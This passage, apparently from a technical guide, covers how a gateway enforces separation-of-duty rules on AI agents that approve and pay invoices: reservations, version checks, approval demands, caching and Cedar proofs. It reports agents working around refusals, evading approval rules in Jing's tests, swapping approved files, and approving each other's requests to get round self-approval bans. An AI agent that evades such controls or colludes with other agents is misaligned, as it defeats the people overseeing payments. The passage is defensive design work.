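A reservation is an entry that the gateway writes before a call runs. If the gateway writes "Dana is editing 4711" before A1's edit runs, it can find that entry when it checks A2's call and refuse the approval without waiting for the edit to finish.

Research on usage control developed this idea in the early 2000s. Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, extended access control to cover what happens during and after access. One of their additions, mutability, lets an access change the attributes that later decisions depend on. Park, Zhang and Sandhu, in *Attribute Mutability in Usage Control*, applied this to a rule that the person who prepares a check may not issue it. Leaving out the conditions on roles and document types, their rule is:

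preUpdate when s prepares o: prepareId(o) = uid(s)

allowed(s, o, issue) ⇒ uid(s) ≠ prepareId(o)

The system writes the preparer's ID on the check before that person starts work on it, and whoever issues the check must have a different ID. R1 has the same form but uses a list of authors.

Park and colleagues note that the system could instead store a list of prepared checks on each user, and they treat this as a design choice. The choice matters more when calls are concurrent, because storing the list on the user means all of Dana's agents update the same record, whereas storing the ID on the invoice limits contention to calls about that invoice.

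Baldo, Di Gianantonio and colleagues (2026), in *Strobilus*, brought such updates to Cedar. A Strobilus program changes Cedar's stored data after the engine has made its decision but before the gateway enforces it. Cedar can't add a name to a set, but Strobilus can make a user a member of a group, and the invoice itself can serve as the group of its authors:

```
forbid (principal,
        action == Action::"approve_invoice",
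        resource)
when { principal in resource };

on allow {
  if (action == Action::"edit_invoice") {
    addParent(principal, resource);
  }
}
```

When the engine allows A1's edit, the second block makes Dana a member of invoice 4711's group. The first block then forbids her from approving the invoice. A company would still need the safeguard for invoices without an author.

This code doesn't cover the case where A2's check comes first. The engine allows the approval because Dana has not edited anything yet. It then allows A1's edit, which may reach the finance system before the approval does. The approval therefore needs a reservation too, and the check on the edit must look for it. If each call writes its own reservation before reading the history, at least one check will find the other call's reservation. Sometimes both will, and the gateway refuses both calls. This works only if every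 gateway reads and writes the same current record. Baldo and colleagues designed Strobilus for a single data store and list races among concurrent agents as future work.

After a crash, a reservation alone doesn't show whether the call ran. For R1, the gateway can safely leave the reservation in place, since Lee can still approve the invoice if he didn't enter it. Leaving a reservation against a spending limit is more disruptive because it blocks other payments until someone checks with the bank.

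### Conditional updates and transactions

With a conditional update, the finance system tests the invoice again at the moment it makes the change. Each invoice has a version number that increases with every edit. Suppose the gateway checks A2's approval against version 7, when Lee is the only author. The server behind `approve_invoice` then runs:

```
UPDATE invoices
SET status = 'approved', version = version + 1
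WHERE id = 4711 AND version = 7;
```

If A1's edit came first, the invoice is now at version 8 and the statement changes nothing. The server reports a conflict, the gateway checks again, and R1 blocks the approval because the list of authors now includes Dana. The edit must update the list and the version number in the same statement as the amount. The database should also enforce the version increase for edits from other programs, including those made on the finance system's own screen.

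If the connection fails before the server replies, the gateway can't tell whether the approval succeeded. Retrying with version 7 does no harm, but the retry fails if the first attempt worked, so the server has to look up who approved the invoice before it reports a failure.

This is probably the best repair for R1, because one invoice record can hold all the relevant facts. It is less suitable for a spending limit calculated from many payment records, which needs a transaction, a group of reads and writes that the database completes as a whole or not at all. Transactions are serializable if running them concurrently always gives the same result as running them one at a time in some order. If three transfers ran simultaneously in serializable transactions, at least one check would count the other two transfers, and the total would exceed the limit.

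An ordinary transaction may not give this guarantee, so developers have to request the serializable setting if the database offers it. Bui and colleagues warn that some widely used databases support transactions only on single rows, and that copies of a database may return slightly old data. The policy check also has to be part of the transaction. PGXN's *Agent Policy Language (APL)*, a PostgreSQL extension, evaluates agent policies through an SQL function, so a server could call it in the same transaction as the update. But its rules about past actions require a session ID, so the company would have to write R1's check against the invoice record instead.

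Transactions can also be made serializable without locks. Bui and colleagues compared two methods for policy engines that run on several servers. In an earlier method by Decat and others, the engine makes a decision, then checks whether any attribute it read has since changed, and starts again if one has. FACADE, the method by Bui and colleagues, keeps several time-stamped versions of each attribute. A request that only reads data never restarts, but an update restarts if a request with a later timestamp has already read the old value.

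They tested both methods on three desktop computers with 5,000 requests, about a tenth of which updated data:

| Method | Number of objects | Restarts | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACADE | 1,000 | 1 | 344 |
| FACADE | 200 | 16 | 295 |
| Decat and others | 1,000 | 1 | 318 |
| Decat and others | 200 | 6 | 305 |

Restarts were rare even with 200 objects, which Bui and colleagues considered unrealistically few. But the requests were random, and agents working through the same queue of invoices would probably collide more often.

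Bui and colleagues also outline how to handle retries after a crash. The client sends the request again with the same ID. The server commits each update together with its request ID and the decision, so it can return the original decision instead of repeating the update. But an agent that receives no answer may make a new call with a new ID. For `release_payment`, the company can use the invoice number as the ID if it pays each invoice only once.

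A transaction can't undo a payment the bank has already made, so the finance system should commit a payment order first. A separate program can then send the order to the bank. If that program crashes and sends the order again, the bank needs the same order number to recognize the duplicate.

### When the invoice changes after the check

A correct decision may be out of date by the time the finance system acts on it. Suppose B1 reads invoice 4711 for Lee when the amount is 11,000 dollars. While the model is generating its next step, A1 raises the amount to 18,000 dollars. B1 then calls `approve_invoice`. R1 allows the call because Lee didn't enter or edit the invoice, but he has approved an amount that neither he nor B1 has seen.

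Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies it in AI agents, where the gap falls between successive tool calls. The paper introduces a benchmark and three defenses: rewriting the prompt, monitoring the data for changes, and fusing two tools into one. Fusing tools substantially narrowed the gap. But if a single tool both read and approved an invoice, B1 could not examine the amount before approval.

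The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers on this problem. One of them found the same race in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change after an agent plans an action and before it acts.

The conditional update closes this gap if it uses the version that B1 read. The gateway can take the version number from B1's last lookup and pass it to the server with the approval. If the gateway looks up the version only when the approval arrives, the update detects changes made in the short interval after the gateway's check but not those made in the longer interval while the model was working.

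A permission can also go out of date before it is used. Chaudhuri (2008), in *On Secure Distributed Implementations of Dynamic Access Control*, analyzed storage systems that rely on capabilities, tokens that let the holder perform an action. He found that the design he studied became unsafe once administrators could revoke access, because an earlier decision may no longer match the current policy. A gateway that gives an agent a signed permission to approve invoice 4711 has the same problem if Dana edits the invoice, or an administrator removes Lee from the approvers, before the agent uses the permission. The finance server should therefore check the invoice's version and Lee's current rights when it receives the permission.

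Money may leave hours after `release_payment` runs. If the payment program looks up V9's bank account only when it contacts the bank, someone can change the account after the checks have passed. The finance system should copy the account number and the amount into the payment order when it authorizes the release, and require a new authorization if either changes.

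## Returning a demand for approval instead of a yes or no

When A1 asks to pay invoice 4711 for Dana, the policy engine should return a demand for approval, because R3 allows the payment only after two people other than Dana have approved the invoice. A plain refusal gives A1 no way to get those approvals, so A1 may try something else. Nick Davis of the identity company Okta, quoted by the OpenID Foundation (2026), says that agents now work around policy limits in increasingly complex ways. Okta has an interest in saying this because it sells products that address the problem, but any agent with a goal and several tools is likely to keep trying after a refusal.

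The usual business procedure is maker-checker, in which one party prepares an action and a different party approves it. To support this procedure, the policy check must be able to return "not until someone approves" as well as yes or no. Only some refusals should lead to a request for approval. For example, two signatures can satisfy R3, but if Dana had created vendor V9, R2 would bar her from paying it no matter who signed.

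### Obligations in XACML and AuthZEN

An obligation is something the enforcement point must do along with a decision, such as obtaining an approval. The idea comes from XACML, the access-control language that the standards body OASIS maintains. An XACML engine can attach an obligation when it permits a call. *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, an OASIS mailing-list discussion, quotes the standard's main safeguard, which is that an enforcement point must deny access unless it understands every obligation and can carry it out.

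That safeguard can block legitimate work. In 2004, a user on an OASIS mailing list imagined a hospital rule that lets a doctor see an X-ray only if the system emails the patient. If the email system is down, the doctor can't see the X-ray. For payments, however, it is better to wait than to skip the approval.

OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Separation of Duties Version 1.0* (2024) uses obligations to supply a stateless engine with a record of past actions. When the engine permits an action, its response also requires the enforcement point to store a record of who did what to which object. The enforcement point must send that record with every later request about the object. In the specification's example, the record shows that Alice raised purchase order 10147, so a policy can refuse her later attempt to approve it. The policy can also set a date after which the enforcement point may delete the record,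 which for R2 would have to be years away.

The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN interface, by Gazitt and colleagues, handles obligations less strictly. The decision is `true` or `false`, with an optional context that may contain obligations. If a gateway can't interpret the context of a `true` decision, it may reject the decision but doesn't have to. If an engine returns `true` with an obligation to obtain two approvals, a gateway that ignores the context could therefore release the money without them.

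McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, avoids this by attaching the demand to a refusal. The draft, which the OpenID Foundation's working group adopted in June 2026, would let the engine answer A1's call like this:

```
{"decision": false,
 "context": {
   "evaluation_id": "ev-812",
   "reason": "approval_required",
   "access_request": {
     "template": "two_approvers",
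     "expires_at": "2026-12-07T10:10:00Z"}}}
```

A gateway that doesn't support the draft reads `false` and blocks the payment. One that supports it reads `access_request` and sends a request to an approval service before the expiry time. The `evaluation_id` links that request to the refused call. After the approval, the gateway queries the engine again and allows the payment only if the engine now returns `true`.

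### Agent frameworks and engines with two answers

Some agent frameworks already have a third answer. AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* describes a package for building agents in which Rego policies can return `allow`, `deny` or `requires-approval`. A `requires-approval` result pauses the run until a person responds. An error in the policy engine blocks the call, but a call that matches no rule goes ahead unless the developer changes the default. The documentation doesn't describe any check on who responds. For R3, a company would have to add one, or Dana could approve her own agent's payment.

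*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a similar layer that returns "allow", "block" or "pending". While a call is pending, the agent does nothing but check for an answer every two seconds, for up to five minutes. This works when a developer is watching the agent, but it doesn't suit invoice 4711, because Lee may be at lunch and the second approver may not be in until tomorrow.

Cedar can only allow or deny, so the gateway has to work out whether an approval would help. For R3, it can send the number of independent approvers in the context:

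```
forbid (principal,
        action == Action::"release_payment",
        resource)
unless {
  (resource has amount && resource.amount <= 10000) ||
  (context has independent_approvers &&
   context.independent_approvers >= 2)
};
```

The gateway first queries Cedar with the actual number of approvals, which is 0 for invoice 4711, and Cedar denies the payment. The gateway then repeats the query with the number set to 2. If Cedar allows the call this time, only the approvals are missing, and the gateway can request them. If Dana had created V9, Cedar would still deny the second query because of R2, and the gateway would refuse the payment without requesting approvals. The gateway must never use the second answer to release a payment, because that answer assumes approvals that nobody has given.

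### Approving the payment of invoice 4711

After the refusal, the procedure has seven steps:

1. The gateway holds the call. It stores the tool name, the arguments, Dana's and A1's identities and the invoice's version, and tells A1 that the payment is waiting. Under McGuinness's draft, the approval service gives the gateway a task ID that still works after a restart, so the approvals can take days.
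2. The gateway shows each approver the exact arguments. `release_payment` may take only an invoice number, so the screen must also show the amount, the vendor and the bank account from the finance system. A1 must not write any of this text.
3. Each approver logs in separately from any agent. A message in Dana's chat saying that Lee agrees proves nothing. A hardware security key that Lee has to touch also stops an agent in his browser from approving for him.
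4. The approval service tests each approver against R1, R3 and R4. McGuinness requires such a check, including for self-approval and conflicts of interest, before the service may report an approval.
5. The service records who approved, when, and a fingerprint of the details on the screen. It also adds an entry such as (Lee, `approve_invoice`, 4711) to the action history.
6. The gateway asks the engine again, using current data and the recorded approvals. The engine can still refuse, for example because an administrator has since removed Lee from the approvers.
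7. The finance system creates the payment order and marks the permission as used in the same transaction.

A draft from the internet standards body IETF (2026) would strengthen the second step by having the finance server itself issue the demand for approval, with a signed description of the payment. Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) points out that the agent then can't describe the operation differently from the server. In many current systems, the agent asks for confirmation in its own words, and the server can't verify what the person agreed to.

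Suppose the service asks for approvals of invoice 4711 and gets these responses. Mina is a colleague who has declared shares in H3, the holding company that owns V9:

| Response | Result | Approvals so far |
|---|---|---|
| Dana approves | Rejected by R1, because her agent entered the invoice | 0 |
| Lee approves | Accepted | 1 |
| Lee approves again through B1 | Not counted, because Lee is the accountable party both times | 1 |
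| Mina approves | Rejected by R4 | 1 |
| Omar approves | Accepted | 2 |

The gateway now queries the engine again and releases the payment. If someone had changed the bank account after Lee's approval, the fingerprint would no longer match, and Lee would have to look at the invoice again.

The approval must also cover only this payment. McGuinness expects most approvals to cover a class of later calls, such as access to a set of documents for a few hours, because agents would otherwise ask too often. That would be dangerous for payments. If Lee's approval covered all of V9's invoices for a day, Dana could enter a false one that afternoon and have it paid without anyone else looking at it.

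*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a stricter kind of permission that applies to one exact action and works only once. In each of 100 trials of the paper's test program for money transfers, 32 requests tried to use the same permission at the same moment, and exactly one succeeded. The program kept its permissions in memory, so a real payment system would also have to make them survive a crash.

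### Testing approvals that apply to exact content

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured how much these two properties matter for agents that run commands and change files on a computer. Jing first tried just telling three language models to get approval before dangerous operations. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations and 94.7% of the attempts to get around the rules. These figures count a request for confirmation as permission.

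Jing then divided the work among four roles outside the model. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". An executor rechecks the approval before running the action, and an auditor reviews the records on a schedule. If the gate returns "ask" and nobody responds in time, the system rejects the action.

The test had 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to evade the rules, 31 attacks on approvals and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. Jing ran them on eight versions of the system, from one with no checks to one with all four roles and an operating-system sandbox. Without checks, 98.3% of the evasion attempts succeeded, leaving out five that could never have run. Four of the other versions show where the improvement came from:

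| Version | Successful evasion attempts | Attacks on approvals blocked | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules applied to the command's text | 43.6% | 2 of 27 | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 19 of 31 | 0% |
| All four roles and a check of the exact content | 30.8% | 28 of 31 | 0% |
| The same with a sandbox | 7.7% | 28 of 31 | 11.1% |

In the third version, the executor compares the file it is about to run with the one the gate approved. This raised the share of blocked attacks on approvals from 61.3% to 90.3%. An earlier version compared only a description of the intended action, so an attacker could get approval for a harmless file and then replace it. When Jing carried out seven such swaps, two deleted a decoy file. After the fix, none ran. Making approvals single-use raised the share of blocked replays, in which an attacker reuses an old approval, from 77.8% to 100%.

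The sandbox accounts for the drop in evasion from 30.8% to 7.7%. It also caused all the false denials, because it blocked writes in some places where the gate's policy allowed them. Jing calculated the 7.7% with a model of the sandbox and then ran many of the attacks against the real one. Of those 66 attacks, 5 succeeded (7.6%), but they weren't the ones the model had predicted, so the close match between the two percentages is partly luck.

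For invoice 4711, the results for approvals matter more than the sandbox's contribution, because a sandbox can't recognize an approval in the finance database. The equivalent of a swapped file is an invoice whose amount or bank account changes after Lee approves it. Approving the invoice's exact details, rather than just "invoice 4711", would catch that change.

Jing found all four faults in the system by running the tests, not by reviewing the design. One was the reusable approval. Another made 31.32% of log entries disappear when eight programs wrote to the log at once, until Jing added a lock. If a lost entry marked an approval as used, someone may be able to use that approval again.

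Jing, the sole author, wrote both the system and the tests and ran the study on one Windows machine. The study didn't cover groups of agents working together. It also didn't measure how well people review requests, because the main results treat every "ask" as if the agent had approved its own action. A careful reviewer would have stopped some of the attacks that Jing counted as successful.

### When another agent approves

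Companies will be tempted to let agents do the approving too. Jing notes that Microsoft recommends using several agents where compliance rules require separation, such as one to prepare a transaction and another to validate it. Jing also quotes an objection from the risk-analysis company Kovrr that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by routing them through each other.

A rule that no agent may approve its own action wouldn't prevent this, because A1 could send the invoice to A2. A prototype by Oracle A-Team starts from that rule but uses two independent, fixed checks to make the decision. One compares the action with the user's original request, and the other applies company policy. Fixed checks can't determine whether an invoice is genuine, so a company that wants a second opinion on that still needs a person or another agent.

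R1 already blocks the simplest form of routing, in which A1 sends its request to A2 for approval, because both agents act for Dana. B1 acts for Lee, so a different person is accountable for its approval, but B1 also needs evidence from a source other than A1's notes, such as the warehouse's scanner log.

The requesting agent must not choose its approver either. Suppose an agent wrongly approves 5% of false invoices. If A1 can ask 20 such agents until one agrees, and their errors are independent, the chance that a false invoice gets through is

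1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The approval service should therefore choose the approver, much as Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random. A refusal should stand until someone changes the invoice. If the agents share a model, their errors won't be independent, so asking 20 of them would help A1 less than the formula implies.

An agent's approval can be a useful second check on small invoices if different people are behind the agents, the agents use separate evidence, and the requester can't choose the approver. It shouldn't replace the people for invoice 4711. R3 exists so that two of Dana's colleagues look at a large payment, and if B1 approves it while Lee is in a meeting, Lee hasn't looked at it.

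### How carefully people review requests

Human approval helps only if people read what they approve. Jing calls humans "persuadable" and describes their decisions as an unmeasured weakness. Yuan and colleagues built a screen where a reviewer can allow or block a call with one click, but they tested the system's detection and speed, not the reviewers. Neither study shows how many bad payments a second person would catch.

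Approvers may receive too many requests to check carefully. If agents prepare 300 large payments a day and each takes two minutes to check, requiring two approvers per payment means 20 hours of checking every day. Few companies will pay for that, so approvers will probably start approving payments without checking them. False alarms add to the load. Yuan and colleagues' system wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. At that rate, an agent making 10,000 calls a day would trigger 120 false alarms.

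Broader approvals would reduce the number of requests, by orders of magnitude if McGuinness's expectation is right. That trade-off is sensible for reading documents, but for payments it is better to ask people about fewer payments, for example by raising R3's limit or having software reject invoices that don't match a purchase order before anyone sees them. The approval screen can also highlight anything unusual, such as a bank account that changed last week.

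A company can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by planting test invoices with a wrong amount or account among the real ones, and making sure the finance system can never pay them. If the reviewers catch all of 30 planted invoices, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. The company can also record how long each approval takes. If a reviewer approves most payments within three seconds, they can't be comparing the bank account with the vendor's record.

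## How long a check takes and which answers can be cached

An approver may take a day to answer, but a policy engine usually answers in a few thousandths of a second. The engine's speed still matters because the gateway checks every tool call, and a slow check tempts developers to skip it or reuse old answers. For n calls, the total delay is

T = n × (h + f + e + w)

where h is the network trip to the policy engine and back, f is the time to fetch the history and other facts, e is the time to evaluate the policy, and w is the time to write the record.

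### Evaluation times

Evaluation is often the smallest of the four parts. *Cedar* (2024), a paper by that language's developers, compared Cedar, OpenFGA and Rego on an Amazon m5.4xlarge server. One test imitated Google Drive, with between 5 and 50 each of users, groups, documents and folders. All policies and data were in memory, and the times below leave out fetching and network traffic:

| Engine | Median, 5 of each | Median, 50 of each | 99th percentile, 50 of each |
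|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 0.004 ms | 0.005 ms | Under 0.01 ms |
| OpenFGA | 0.089 ms | 0.219 ms | 3.012 ms |
| Rego | 0.076 ms | 0.676 ms | 1.933 ms |

The test favored Cedar somewhat. The test relied on nested groups and folders, which a Rego author has to program by hand, and Rego scaled much better when the application worked out the nesting in advance. OpenFGA's in-memory store is mainly a debugging tool. The gap would probably be smaller for R1, which involves no nesting. All three engines are also several versions newer now.

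The time a check takes also depends on the number of policies. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports typical times under 1 ms with hundreds of policies. For larger sets, an application can use policy slicing, which passes the engine only the policies whose scope covers the current user and object. R1's `forbid` rule covers every user and every invoice, so it belongs in every slice. If a faulty index left it out, Dana could approve her own invoices.

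Cedar's figures don't include the time to search a history. The closest published figures for that come from Palumbo and colleagues, who timed FORGE with several dozen airline rules and 32 agents running at once. The median decision took 0.19 ms measured at the monitor and 0.72 ms measured from the agent's program. *AgentWall* (2026), which checks the calls of agents on a user's own computer, averaged 0.198 ms per call on a Mac, but over only a handful of test calls.

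AWS provides a metric called `TemporalLatency` for temporal policies on AgentCore but gives no typical values, so a company has to measure the latency on its own traffic.

### Forty calls under three layouts

The policy engine can run as a library inside the gateway's program, as a sidecar (a separate program on the same machine) or as a remote service. The library should not run inside the agent's program.

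The estimate below uses 0.2 ms for evaluation and assumes 5 ms each for fetching facts and writing the record. The sidecar's 0.5 ms is roughly the difference between FORGE's two measurements. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a service 1,000 km away adds at least 10 ms for the round trip.

| Layout | Network | Fetch | Evaluate | Write | One check | 40 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
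| In-process engine | 0 ms | 5 ms | 0.2 ms | 5 ms | 10.2 ms | 0.41 s |
| Local sidecar | 0.5 ms | 5 ms | 0.2 ms | 5 ms | 10.7 ms | 0.43 s |
| Remote service | 10 ms | 5 ms | 0.2 ms | 5 ms | 20.2 ms | 0.81 s |

Models are far slower than the checks. In one of FORGE's tests, a small model running without checks took 5.3 seconds on average to read a document and email a summary, which suggests about two seconds per call. At that rate, 40 calls take 80 seconds, and the checks add between 0.5% and 1% to that time. The percentage would be smaller for a larger model that reasons at length before each call.

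Moving the engine from a sidecar into the gateway saves only 0.02 seconds over the whole task. The number of lookups matters more. Suppose the finance database is also 1,000 km from the gateway, so each lookup takes 15 ms. If the gateway fetches the invoice, the vendor and the caller's interests one after another, 40 checks with a remote engine take 2.4 seconds. A single combined query reduces this to 1.2 seconds.

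Writing the record safely also takes time. Jing found that using a lock and a forced disk write to stop log entries from disappearing made each write about 4.5 times slower. A gateway that writes a reservation before each call and a result afterwards incurs this delay twice per call.

### Why a longer history slows the check

If the gateway keeps the history as a plain list and reads all of it for every check, check time grows in proportion to the number of entries. In Jing's approval system, starting the search from the end of a 50,000-line log cut the time to find the newest entry from 164 ms to 0.83 ms.

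Searching from the end doesn't speed up R1 much. To allow Lee's approval, the engine has to confirm that Lee never entered the invoice, which means reading every line of a plain list. With an index on party, action and object, the engine needs only one lookup, whether or not an entry exists.

According to InfoQ, AWS acknowledges that the time to evaluate a Dogwood condition can depend on the length of the event log. AgentCore's limits of 24 hours and three temporal operators per policy also limit how much searching a policy can require. A company that needs a longer window can store a summary and update it with each new event:

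| Condition | What to store | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| X happened within w | Time of the latest X | Is it less than w ago? |
| X happened within w, and Y has held since | Time of the latest X, deleted when Y stops holding | Is a time stored, and is it less than w ago? |
| Total paid in the past day | 25 hourly totals | Add them up, including all of the oldest hour |
| Approved by two different people | Set of approvers | Does it have at least two members? |

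Hourly totals are a summary that slightly overstates the past day's spending, so a check that uses them may refuse a payment that is within the limit but won't allow one that exceeds it. The list of authors on an invoice is also a summary, and it stays short no matter how many other invoices the company processes.

The gateway also needs to store taint labels with each event, because FORGE's graph can contain 4,950 links for a conversation of 100 messages. It can then label a new event by combining only the labels of the events directly before it. FORGE made its fast decisions during airline tasks that lasted about a minute, so they don't show how it would perform after an agent has worked for a week.

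### How a cached answer becomes wrong

A cache stores an answer and reuses it when the same question comes up again. How long the answer stays correct depends on the form of the rule. Past events don't change, but new ones arrive and old ones drop out of the window:

| Rule | Cached allow | Cached deny |
|---|---|---|
| Deny if the party did X within w | Wrong as soon as the party does X | Right until w has passed since the latest X |
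| Allow only if somebody did Y within w | Right until w has passed since the latest Y | Wrong as soon as somebody does Y |

R1 has the first form, with no time limit. Suppose A2 checks whether Dana may approve an invoice that Lee entered, and the gateway caches "allow" for five minutes. If A1 then edits the invoice for Dana, A2 can still approve it until the cached answer expires, just as it could when the engine reloaded its history only every five minutes. Without the cache, the gap that Dana's agents could exploit would last less than a second.

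A wrong cached allow can release money, while a wrong deny only delays legitimate work. Under a rule like R1, the party it restrains can make a cached allow wrong by its next action, so the company should be much more cautious about caching allows under such a rule.

When a rule has a time limit that starts at an event, a cached answer must expire when that limit ends. For example, one policy that Kekatos and colleagues tested lets an agent run a command only within 8 hours of an authorization. If a gateway checks 6 hours after the authorization, it should cache "allow" for only 2 hours. If it cached the answer for 8 hours, it would still accept the command 13 hours after the authorization.

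Some rules combine both forms. Under R3, a new approval can turn a deny into an allow, but if one of the approvers then edits the invoice, the answer becomes deny again, so neither answer can be safely cached without checking for new events. A spending limit restricts caching further. Each payment uses up part of the limit, so an allow is good for only one payment.

When several rules apply to a call, a cached allow is valid only until the result of any rule changes. A cached deny is valid as long as at least one reason for it still holds. The gateway should therefore store the reason with each cached deny, because some reasons last longer than others. If a call was denied because Dana entered the invoice, that reason will stay true. If it was denied because the invoice has no recorded author, one might be recorded a second later.

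### Cache keys, lifetimes and invalidation

Caching final allows for R1 saves very little. Each person normally approves an invoice once, so the gateway would rarely reuse the answer, and reusing it would save perhaps 10 ms on a call that took the model two seconds. The company should mostly cache facts and lasting denials:

| What to cache | Key | Lifetime | Clear it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny because Dana entered invoice 4711 | Party, action, invoice, policy version | Until the rule's window ends | A colleague takes over the entry, or someone grants an exception |
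| Who created a vendor | Vendor number | Days | Someone merges or corrects vendor records |
| Whom an agent acts for | Agent and person | Seconds | An administrator changes the assignment |
| Allow under R1, if at all | Party, action, invoice, invoice version, policy version | Until the next edit | The invoice version changes |

The cache key for a separation-of-duty decision must include the accountable party. If the gateway stores an answer under A2's name only, it may fail to clear that answer when A1 edits the invoice. The key also needs every argument the policy reads, such as an amount or a bank account. Otherwise the gateway could reuse an answer for a $9,000 payment on an $18,000 one. If the key includes the policy version, old answers stop matching when an administrator changes a rule.

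Including the invoice version in the cache key works the same way, but the gateway must know the current version. It can check this with a conditional update, which succeeds only if the invoice still has the cached version. This protects R1, because every edit changes the version, but not R4, because Lee can buy shares in the vendor's parent company without anyone editing the invoice.

Messages to clear a cached entry can reach a gateway late or get lost, so every cached allow also needs a maximum lifetime. If the gateway stores the record of whom an agent acts for and reuses it for 30 seconds, the agent could make about 15 more calls, at two seconds each, after an administrator removes its assignment. That may be acceptable for reading invoices, but `release_payment` should use a fresh lookup.

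### Stale relationship data

A relationship engine may hold several copies of its data, some slightly out of date. Suppose Lee declares his shares in H3 at 10:00, and B1 tries to approve invoice 4711 a moment later. If the engine reads a copy that doesn't contain the declaration yet, it allows the approval despite R4.

Zanzibar, Google's relationship engine, handles this with consistency tokens, which Pang and colleagues call "zookies". Each token represents a point in time. When an application saves new content, it gets a token from Zanzibar and stores it with that content. It sends the token with later checks, and Zanzibar must use data at least as recent as the token. Slightly older data can meet this condition, so Zanzibar can answer most checks from a nearby copy. Pang and colleagues reported that 95% of checks took less than 10 ms.

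For R1, the finance system can write the tuple for Dana's edit, receive a token and save that token on the invoice with the new amount. When A2 asks to approve the invoice, the gateway sends the token to the engine, which then has to take Dana's edit into account.

The same token doesn't solve Lee's case. If invoice 4711 was last edited on Monday and Lee declares his shares on Tuesday, the invoice's token only guarantees data as recent as Monday's. The gateway should therefore request the latest data for approvals and payments, even if that takes longer. The facts can also change after a check that uses the latest data, so the finance system still needs the conditional update.

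### The cost of refused calls

A refusal can add far more time than the check that produced it, because the agent responds by trying something else. In FORGE's drug-safety test, the monitor blocked 40 requests over 15 runs, and runs took an average of 7.9 seconds longer with FORGE than without it. That is about 3 seconds per blocked request, roughly 4,000 times FORGE's median decision time as measured from the agent's program. The cost of the model calls rose from 5.9 to 7.1 cents per run.

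The extra time depends on how often the policy blocks calls. On the airline tasks, FORGE blocked calls in 68 of 600 runs, and the average run took 67.1 seconds without FORGE and 70.7 with it. On AgentDojo, the average run took 5.93 seconds without FORGE, 7.70 with the provenance policy and 10.18 with the stricter FIDES policy.

A company that wants faster agents should therefore try to reduce avoidable refusals before it tunes the engine. When R1 blocks A2, the gateway can return a short reason, such as "someone other than Dana must approve this invoice", so the agent has no reason to retry with different arguments. A cached deny answers a retry sooner, but the company has already paid for the model call that produced the retry. The gateway can limit these wasted calls by pausing the agent after, say, three refusals of the same action on the same invoice.

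## Proving that a policy set keeps duties apart

Tests on sample calls can miss a combination of people, groups and invoices that nobody thought to try. For rules written in plain Cedar, a company can also prove that the policies never allow a call that breaks R1. The proof covers only what the policies decide, and the tools that produce it don't work on Dogwood's conditions about past events.

### Asking a solver for a violation

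The proof uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. This is a program that takes a logical formula with unknowns and either finds values that make it true or shows that none exist. The "theories" are built-in rules about numbers, text, sets and so on. Take this formula, where the amount is a whole number:

amount > 10,000 ∧ amount < 10,002

A solver looks for values that make a formula true. If the formula requires a whole number above 10,000 and below some upper limit, the solver might return 10,001. If the upper limit were 10,001, no whole number would fit, and the solver would report that the formula is unsatisfiable. To prove that a policy set is safe, a company writes a formula describing an unsafe call that the policies allow. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such call exists. Otherwise, the solver's values show how to make one.

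Cedar's symbolic compiler translates policies into formulas of this kind, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes. The caller and the invoice become unknowns. The invoice's amount becomes an unknown function from invoices to numbers, and group membership becomes an unknown function from users to sets of groups. The formula therefore covers every possible staff list, not only today's. If P1, P2 and so on are the conditions of the permit rules, and F1, F2 and so on those of the forbid rules, the compiler combines them as

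allow = (P1 ∨ P2 ∨ …) ∧ ¬(F1 ∨ F2 ∨ …)

A rule that causes an error counts as false here, just as Cedar skips it at runtime.

A question is decidable if some procedure always reaches the correct answer. Cedar's lack of loops helps make questions about its policies decidable, but nested groups cause difficulty. A member of a team must also count as a member of the team's department, and no group may contain itself. Stating these rules for all groups would make the problem undecidable, and *Cedar* warns that the solver could then time out or return "unknown". Since a policy can reach only a few entities, such as the caller and the groups the policy names, the compiler states the rules for those entities alone, which keeps the problem decidable.

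Rego is much harder to analyze. It is based on Datalog, and *Cedar* points out that no procedure can decide whether two arbitrary Datalog programs are equivalent.

### The Lean proofs

A mistake in the translation could make a faulty policy set look safe. Cedar's developers therefore wrote the compiler in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. In 2024 they had proved the translation correct only on paper. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, presents the Lean proofs, which establish two properties of each analysis:

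- Soundness: if the analysis finds no violation, no violation exists.
- Completeness: if the analysis reports a violation, its example is real.

Completeness took extra work because a solver's answer may include impossible details, such as an unrelated group that contains itself. Torlak added a step that removes memberships that the policies can't reach and turns the rest into a proper Cedar request with its data. The proofs took 505 hours, compared with 111 for the software they cover, and exposed subtle bugs in how the compiler simplified formulas and handled errors.

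Both properties assume that the solver is correct. AWS's production service also runs a Rust rewrite that the Lean proofs don't cover directly. Its developers compare the two versions on random inputs every day. *Cedar* reports that the same method had already found nearly two dozen bugs in Cedar.

The analysis is fast enough to run on every policy change. In Torlak's tests on eight example applications, the median query took less than 20 ms to generate and less than 40 ms to solve. A demonstration tool found possible mistakes in three of the eight applications.

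### Comparing two versions of the rules

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* announced the open-source release of the compiler and a command-line tool. The tool compares an old policy set with a new one, separately for each action:

| Result | Meaning | Example for `approve_invoice` |
|---|---|---|
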